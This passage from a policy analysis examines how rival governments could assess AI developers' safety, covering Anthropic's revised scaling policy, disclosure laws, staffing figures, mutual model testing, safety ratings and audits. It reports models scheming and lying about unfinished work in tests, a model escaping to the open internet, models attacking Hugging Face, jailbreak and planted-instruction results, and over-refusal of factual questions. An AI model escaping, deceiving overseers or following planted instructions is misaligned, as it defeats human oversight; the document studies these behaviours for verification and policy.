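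The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In place of the promise, it now publishes safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

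Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticised this change as dropping a "veneer of safety". It also disappointed people who had seen the policy as a way for Anthropic to bind itself. In the company's defence, earlier versions had already allowed it to revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, but this also means the original promise was never as firm as many readers believed. A promise to stop is most valuable when competitors are pressing ahead, and Anthropic now says it can't make one for those conditions.

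For a foreign government, the change is mostly evidence about what Anthropic is willing to do, since its engineers are no worse at noticing a dangerous model than they were in January. It also bears on competence, because a competent developer contains the dangers it finds, and one that keeps going after finding a serious fault has not done so.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both concerning models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good. A Chinese developer that could prove its safety competence would therefore help to trigger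 the second commitment. If even one leading Chinese developer could not, that commitment would not apply, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

### Judging whether the rules are adequate

Developers don't claim to know which rules would be sufficient. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections would then make it safe. OpenAI hopes to write safety cases for its training runs, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

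Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a good rule. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' worth of progress in one year, and automated research is a plausible cause. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

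In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet this second condition merely because progress would have been much slower without AI. If AI tools made research three times faster while other obstacles made it three times slower, the overall pace would not change and the condition would not be met. This choice is defensible because the company wants to catch runaway acceleration, but a foreign government could reasonably want a warning well before that point, when AI systems are doing most of the research and people are checking less of it.

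Anthropic has two arrangements for outside review. Roughly once a year, it pays a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. A favourable result could support the claim that Anthropic keeps its rules, but wouldn't show whether the rules are useful. Separately, outside experts may examine the reasoning in a risk report and publish their disagreements. Anthropic must arrange this only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for it. OpenAI has gone further in one respect by letting four outside organisations work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

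### Disclosure duties in California and the EU

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, as quoted by METR, requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

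European Union law is tougher than California's. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, 300 times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

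Both laws make a developer's statements more believable, because the developer now risks punishment for breaking its promises. They also give companies a reason to promise less. California requires a company to follow its own framework but sets few standards for its contents, so a company takes the least legal risk by publishing vague rules.

Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that Californian law requires. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond the legal minimum. A regulator may therefore find OpenAI's rule on halting development harder to enforce than the rules in the legal document. The legal document does, however, cover smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths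 or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

The EU code can force a company to look further ahead, because it requires developers to divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for hacking, and the top one matches the Critical threshold that Astra met a few months later. OpenAI would apparently have to define a fourth tier to offer Astra in Europe under the code.

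Foreign governments see only part of the evidence. The public can read the Californian frameworks and a report on each new model, with sensitive details removed. A state emergency office also receives risk summaries for models that companies use internally, but keeps them confidential. In Europe, companies that follow the code send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and must publish summaries only in some cases. Chinese officials have no right to see the confidential material. They might still find the European checks somewhat reassuring, since the Commission has less reason than an American regulator to protect American companies.

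### Counting safety staff

A government might also ask how many people at a foreign company work on safety. Developers define safety work differently, so their figures are not comparable. One may count only researchers who study how to keep models under control, while another may also count lawyers, security guards and the people who remove abusive content.

Suppose a company has 1,000 technical employees, of whom 40 study loss of control. If it relabels 160 engineers who block spam and fraud as safety staff, it can truthfully report that 20% of its technical employees work on safety, up from 4%. Nobody has changed jobs, and the company is no better at stopping a model that has escaped human control. The larger figure is also hard to disprove, because blocking fraud does make a product safer.

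Reorganisation can make a safety team's staffing figure fall even if nobody leaves the company. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the two sides agreed on much of what had happened. Senior staff in existing teams had taken charge of particular dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI added that its leaders in these areas all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. A headcount would probably have shown no change, while a count of people in a team called "Preparedness" could have dropped to zero. Neither figure would have shown whether Constantin was right to worry that no single team now had an overview of the risks.

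Departures are somewhat more informative, because a company can't easily relabel a resignation. In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling highly advanced AI left, and the company dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI had left. But people also leave for more money or to start companies, and a lack of resignations over safety may mean only that a company hired people who don't worry about it.

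The authority of safety staff matters more than their number, since ten people who can stop a release may prevent more accidents than a hundred who can only give advice. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay, but the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision together. Neither company's framework gives ordinary safety researchers a veto. A foreign government would learn more from a list of each time safety staff asked for a delay, with the outcome, than from any staffing figure. Neither company has promised to publish such a list.

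Anthropic promises to show the complete version of each risk report to at least 200 employees, and not to use contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Before July 2026, all employees with ordinary clearance could read the complete version. Even with the smaller audience, a company that wanted to publish a false report would have to deceive at least 200 well-informed people or count on all of them to keep quiet.

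## Could developers and governments test each other's models?

Safety frameworks, system cards and staffing figures all come from the developer. A foreign tester who runs the developer's model gets independent evidence, but mostly about the model rather than the people who built it.

In the hypothetical example, a developer's model found a route to the open internet and used it for some hours. A foreign tester could build a similar closed environment and count how often the model tries to get out, but this would not measure how quickly the developer's engineers notice an escape. That would require a review of the organisation, like those nuclear operators carry out when they visit one another's power stations.

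A tester can still learn about the organisation by comparing the test results with the developer's system card. If the tester finds a serious fault that the card doesn't mention, the developer either missed or hid it. If the card already describes the fault, the developer's own testing probably works.

### Levels of access

How much a tester can conclude depends on what the developer lets them use.

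| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the answers | How the released product behaves | Whether good behaviour comes from the model or from filters around it |
| Version with safeguards removed | Do the same with a copy that rarely refuses | What the model could do for an attacker, or if the filters failed | Whether the copy matches the model on sale |
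| Weights (the trained parameters) | Run the model privately, retrain it and study its inner workings | What the model can do and how it behaves, in far more detail | How the developer trained the model and guards it |
| Internal records | Read logs, incident reports and records of decisions | How the organisation tests, monitors and responds | Whatever staff never wrote down or later removed |

A tester who has access only to the public interface reveals every question to the developer. A government that wants to know whether a rival's model could help someone make a pathogen has to send it questions about pathogens, and the rival may learn from them what that government's scientists know or fear. The developer can also change the model between rounds of tests.

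*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on a published standard for outside evaluators. Under that standard, evaluators must at least be free to ask the model any question, and ideally have access to its inner workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they test and how they present the results. Adan and colleagues argue that a tester who can see only a model's answers can't rigorously assess many of its safety properties.

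American developers already give their own government more than that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test models before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Doolpa (2026), citing CNBC and Reuters, reports that developers will also supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. No Chinese tester has comparable access to American models.

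### The OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models, and on 27 August both published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests, so the testers had slightly better access than ordinary customers.

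OpenAI tested four kinds of behaviour:

- **Keeping to instructions.** In one test the model's hidden instructions contained a password, and users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores.
- **Resisting jailbreaks**, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms. The Claude models seemed to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but when staff read the answers they put most of the gap down to mistakes by the automatic grader. The Claude models did have one clear weakness, which was answering harmful requests reworded as questions about the past.
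- **Avoiding false statements.** Without access to the web, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused far less often and made more errors.
- **Scheming**, meaning breaking the rules or lying about it when goals conflict. OpenAI put each model through 13 simulated jobs, 100 times each. In one, the model had to complete an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished. The lowest rates of scheming came from o3 and Sonnet 4, and there was almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

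Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine human oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Techzine says the same of o4-mini, while Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that it was in line with Anthropic's own models. Both reports may be right, since a model can do well overall and badly in one area.

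OpenAI warned against reading the results as a ranking. Each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. OpenAI had designed nearly all the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models, so the Claude models might have had weaknesses it never looked for. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, and OpenAI did not try to estimate how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time the reports came out.

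OpenAI published results in which a competitor's models beat its own, which could give a foreign government some comfort. A competitor also has a motive to find faults that a developer might overlook. But these two companies are based in the same city, under the same laws, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Even so, they didn't fully trust each other. Engadget notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month, over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new models.

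### The agreement that fell through in 2026

The two companies nearly made a more formal arrangement the following year, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding contract, each company would test the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, through their programming interfaces and promise not to keep the other's data.

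The companies then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). Ehsan, a financial writer, offers two explanations. One is that a tester learns where a competitor's model fails and can use that model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The other is legal liability, because if a competitor warns a company in writing about a dangerous fault and the company releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms can use that warning as evidence in court.

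The liability argument is plausible, and it would also apply to warnings from a Chinese tester. But it doesn't explain why both companies accepted the same risk in 2025, when they published their findings. They may have run out of time or preferred other testers. The episode is therefore only modest evidence against mutual testing, though the terms were mild and the companies had tested each other's models before.

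Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that leading American and Chinese companies evaluate one another's models before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported the proposal alongside a warning that a sweeping AI deal between Trump and Xi was unlikely. Musk's proposal went further than what OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on, because their draft left out unreleased models.

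### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Governments have more practice than companies at testing models together. In 2024, institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China has not joined. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain took over as coordinator, according to DSIT, the British technology department.

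Adan and colleagues (November 2026) found three published joint exercises. In one, a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same well-known set of school maths problems. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how they extracted the model's final answers and how long they let it reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

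The gap was wider on a reading test, where the model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the American team ran it and 73.3 when the British team did. The Americans had put more work into writing instructions that helped the model do well, so the two teams had measured slightly different things, and neither had made a mistake this time.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to test the models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, generally by no more than about 10 to 15%. They based most of the results on a single run and noted that human graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the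 same prompt again.

The latest joint exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with about 1,500 tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *International joint testing exercise* that one model behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35%. The two AI systems that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In separate hacking tests led by Britain, the agents ran into bugs in the test software on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their skill.

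These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and they are poor evidence about any particular developer. The reports on the second and third exercises don't reveal which model got which results. The full report on the third, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), discusses Mandarin in detail, but readers can't use it to judge a named company.

The 6.5-point gap in the pilot shows why China's absence matters. The institutes were friendly and their experts met every week, but they still had to share code to discover that a technical mistake caused the gap. If American and Chinese teams got scores that far apart, each might suspect the other of lying, and they would have no history of resolving such disagreements and no agreed way to do it.

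China has also had no part in writing the network's methods. Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model's best performance. A Chinese laboratory could follow it, but Beijing has little reason to treat it as neutral. NIST (2026), the American agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use network discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

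The United States isn't listed as a participant in the second or third exercise either, so the two countries with the strongest developers were both missing from the network's most recent tests.

Adan and colleagues warn that joining a test may not mean running the models. In all three exercises, the institutes that took the lead also ran the models. Kenya began by grading answers and later helped design tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. A Chinese institute that only translated prompts for an American-led test would gain little evidence on which its own government should rely.

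### American tests of Chinese models

A government can also test a rival's model without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, whose open weights it could download. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot.

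These results are useful evidence about how well the models resist misuse, but weaker evidence about loss of control, and they provide little information about how DeepSeek tests or monitors models inside the company. CAISI also ran the models without the filters that DeepSeek can add to its own online service, so the results are not fully comparable with those for American products.

Beijing had obvious reasons to dismiss the evaluation. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also marked the models down for repeating Chinese government narratives, which has nothing to do with preventing accidents. As with the American aviation ratings, a poor result benefited the evaluating country's own industry. It is unclear whether any Chinese officials privately accepted the findings. DeepSeek's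 researchers had conceded some of the weaknesses that same month, writing in Nature that jailbreaks could make its R1 model produce dangerous content and that anyone could retrain a public model to weaken its protections.

Chinese organizations have also tested American models. Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed a range of models in 2025, including American ones. Concordia AI, which helped write the laboratory's framework, runs a platform that regularly compares Chinese and American models on dangerous abilities. Unlike CAISI, neither organization is part of the government, though the laboratory has government backing.

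American testers can run open-weight Chinese models in private, but Chinese testers can reach the strongest American models only through an interface the developer controls, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. This imbalance depends on commercial choices that could change. Alibaba, for instance, has kept some of its largest models closed, and American companies release some open-weight models. For now, American developers would have to grant special access to give foreign testers the same freedom with their best models.

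### The fear of copying

American companies are reluctant to grant such access partly because of the risk of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A tester collects thousands of answers and could in principle train a model on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information since at least April 2026 to detect Chinese distillation attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

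The dispute has since reached governments. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere distil their own models, and the practice isn't in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. The two governments therefore disagree about whether the Chinese companies' alleged distillation is wrong.

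This fear should count less against mutual testing if the number of questions is small. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is over 2,500 times the 6,000 or so prompts that the institutes translated for their multilingual test. A company that wanted to copy a model would gain little from a test limited to a few thousand questions, especially if it could buy far more answers through disguised accounts. The fear is much more reasonable if the tester wants the weights, which are the model itself.

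A government that tests a rival's model and finds a way to make it ignore its instructions could save the method for an attack. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also worry that joint work could improve a rival's AI, expose weapons secrets through tests of dangerous knowledge, or let one side hide a backdoor in shared software. They think rivals can cooperate more safely on shared protocols and on methods for verifying claims about AI.

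### A minimal exchange

The United States and China could limit these risks by starting with tests of released models that involve no weapons knowledge. OpenAI's scheming scenarios are a good template. An American official who fears a runaway Chinese model would want to know whether it breaks a promise to its supervisor or lies about unfinished work, and neither government would give away much by asking. A simple exchange could have four steps:

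1. The two sides agree on the tasks, the exact version of each model, the settings, the scoring and the number of attempts.
2. Each side runs the tests at home on its own country's models. It sends the other side every score, along with a digital fingerprint of the full transcripts, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. Each side picks some of the other's tasks at random and repeats them on the released model.
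4. Where the results differ, engineers from both sides compare code and transcripts before either government accuses the other of cheating.

The tasks should have outcomes that a computer can check, such as whether the model changed a forbidden file. Otherwise the two sides would disagree over the grading, as human and AI graders did in the institutes' tests. Each side should also be able to inspect the testing software for backdoors. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to take photographs, similarly allowed the observed country to inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty, but not because these inspections failed.

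American testers could download Chinese open-weight models and repeat their sample on them. Chinese testers would need permission to use American models, with a cap on the number of questions and a promise not to keep the answers for training. The 2026 draft between OpenAI and Anthropic contained a similar promise about data.

Repeating even a small sample would deter widespread falsification. Suppose each side runs 1,000 tasks and the other repeats 100 of them. If a country has falsified 50 results, the chance that the sample misses all 50 is about 0.4%. If it has falsified 10, the chance of missing all 10 is about 35%.

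This assumes that repeating a task always exposes a false result. But a model may behave differently each time, so some honestly reported results would not match. A model that truly passes 95% of tasks would usually pass between 91 and 99 of the 100 repeats. The checkers could therefore catch a country that had invented its results, but not one that had exaggerated by a percentage point or two. Running each sampled task many times would help, but the checkers would have to send more questions.

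Even honest results would leave rare failures undetected. OpenAI's scheming tests gave each model 1,300 attempts (13 × 100). If a model behaved well in all of them, a tester could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.23% of the time in such situations. A company whose model faced a million similar situations a day could still see up to about 2,300 failures daily. Because the tests would be named in advance, the developer could also prepare its model for them, or the model might recognise them.

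The exchange would also miss models that developers use only in-house. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's test environment at the time, so a foreign tester with a customer's access would not have seen them.

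## Would foreign governments trust independent ratings and audits?

A foreign government needs somebody else to assess how a developer handles the models it keeps in-house. Raters score many companies against one list of questions, mostly from published documents, while auditors examine a single company and see records it keeps from the public. A rater can cover American and Chinese developers without anyone's permission, but has to trust most of what the developers publish.

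### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute, an American non-profit that also campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the fourth edition in July and graded nine companies.

Its staff began with 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a company's models before release and whether the company protects whistleblowers. They grouped these into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping extremely capable AI under control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They collected system cards, research papers, news reports and public test scores up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, replied.

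Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. They could decide how much each indicator mattered within a domain. The Institute turned the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
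|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | UK, American-owned | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

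Some of these gaps are tiny, such as Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud. Even in a domain graded by all seven reviewers, one reviewer changing a grade by a full letter would move a company's overall score by about 0.024 (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6), enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead. The gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek is much more reliable. An official who fears runaway AI would do better to look at the existential safety grades than at the overall grades. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, and Meta did no better than DeepSeek.

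### Low grades for silent companies

DeepSeek's F for risk assessment could mean that the company hardly tests its models for dangerous abilities, or that it tests them but doesn't publish the results. The Institute admits that it struggles to separate poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. One developer might practise shutting down a runaway model every month and report the results only to its regulator, while another has never tried. If neither publishes anything, reviewers have no grounds for grading them differently.

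This problem is worst for Chinese companies, which deal more with regulators and make fewer public promises. Chinese rules require them to file details of their algorithms and complete security assessments before release, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The Institute gives its reviewers a summary of these rules so they don't judge Chinese companies by American norms alone. But the rules are only a partial excuse. No binding national rule in China explicitly covers the extreme risks of frontier AI, so a company could obey them all without ever testing for loss of control.

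The reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of information about governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The absence of reports is weak evidence in a company's favour, because employees who are afraid to speak don't report retaliation either.

A low grade is probably stronger evidence against an American company than against a Chinese one, because a careful American developer would very likely have published something by now, while a careful Chinese one might not have.

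### Scoring safety frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, used a more detailed method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 10% for barely acknowledging it, then 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% as the commitments become more thorough. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". The criteria have different weights within four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

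- identifying risks
- analysing and evaluating them
- treating them, for example with security and safeguards
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers had chosen a demanding standard and expected low marks, but some of the gaps are serious. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of danger it wasn't already looking for. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies described research they hoped to do on loss of control, but few described protections against it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

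The study includes no Chinese company, because none had published a framework to score.

The order at the top depends on the weights. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 in the four dimensions, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35. With equal weights, Anthropic leads by 34.3 to 33.3. Suppose a foreign government thinks good governance is easy to describe on paper, so it cuts the weight of that dimension to 10% and gives the other three 30% each:

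Anthropic: 0.3 × (26 + 21 + 41) + 0.1 × 49 = 31.3

OpenAI: 0.3 × (32 + 28 + 38) + 0.1 × 35 = 32.9

OpenAI now leads, and would lead with any governance weight below about 19%. G42, an Emirati company, drops from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the Index. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. But Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the Index, while Meta is one percentage point ahead in the study. Stelling and colleagues noticed a similar difference from an earlier edition of the Index. They explain that Meta's framework commits it more explicitly to working out how disasters might happen, while Google DeepMind's has more phrases like "may be updated". The Index also counts research and system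 cards, which the study leaves out.

The two raters agree on who comes first but differ in how harshly they mark. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, while the Index's reviewers gave its framework a B-, though by then Anthropic had issued a new version. The Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI had gathered, so a foreign government shouldn't count the two results as independent.

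### A cheap filter that companies can game

A foreign government can consult a rating for free, without exposing anyone's secrets, and compare companies in both countries on the same questions. It can quickly identify developers with no published framework or no outside testers, and ask them about it first. If a developer calls a commitment impractical, the government can point to a competitor that has made it. The Index's panel failed an American and a French company as well as a Chinese one, which makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss DeepSeek's grade as national bias.

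The main objection is that companies can earn better ratings through paperwork. Stelling and colleagues check whether a company's safety framework describes a process, not whether the process works. They calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision any competitor has written for each criterion. They present this as evidence that companies could do better, but a company with the median score could also triple it by copying those provisions into its framework, without changing how it trains or monitors its models. California could then fine the company for breaking its own rules, but only if someone discovered the violation.

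The Index has the same weakness. If DeepSeek raised its grade for information sharing from a D- to Anthropic's B+, its overall score would rise from 0.47 to about 0.9. That would put it level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and well ahead of xAI, even if its engineers changed nothing. One of the ten indicators in that domain is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the Institute lists among its own projects. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

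Good reviewers can correct for some of this. The Index's panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. But journalists had exposed that case, and reviewers have no similar help with a company nobody has investigated. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a system card. Outsiders noticed because they expected to read that document, but they would not have noticed if xAI had skipped an internal drill.

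A rating is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers to question, but a poor reason to stop questioning one.

### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include safety researchers and people who want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

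The signatories make several kinds of accusation against Anthropic. They say it has weakened its safety pledges, a claim about practice that anyone can check against the company's published policies. They also say it is racing to build AI that improves itself, a judgement of strategy that someone could share even if they thought Anthropic had the best tests and containment in the industry. Their complaints about safety branding and lobbying concern marketing and politics, and the charge that the company wants to "amass power" concerns its motives. A foreign official could accept all these accusations and still not know whether Anthropic's engineers would notice a model escaping.

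One signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The two verdicts are compatible, because the Index mainly shows that Anthropic looks better than its competitors, and its reviewers also criticised the company for racing towards self-improving AI. But officials in Beijing could quote whichever verdict supported their argument.

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a careful company shouldn't stop alone. That argument can also be used to defend staying in the race, and the signatories evidently don't accept it. Some of the company's critics are former allies, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

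### What an auditor with inside access can check

An auditor could find out whether a silent company is careful or careless. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a model's internals, how the company trained the model and divides its computing power between projects, and the records of its safety decisions. The auditors would check the company's public claims against this evidence, and judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would also examine models that the company uses only internally, and its protection against theft.

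Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** is the best that outside reviewers of AI companies currently do. The proposal recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** adds a review of the whole organisation, and is the early goal for the leading companies.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** need more research first. AAL-4 is the "treaty-grade" level for ruling out deception.

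In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, three weeks of deep access to review how the company monitors its own AI agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

An audit soon goes out of date because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

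Auditors would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a shorter version without the confidential information. A foreign government would probably receive only the shorter version, so its confidence would depend heavily on who wrote it.

### Who would be credible to a rival

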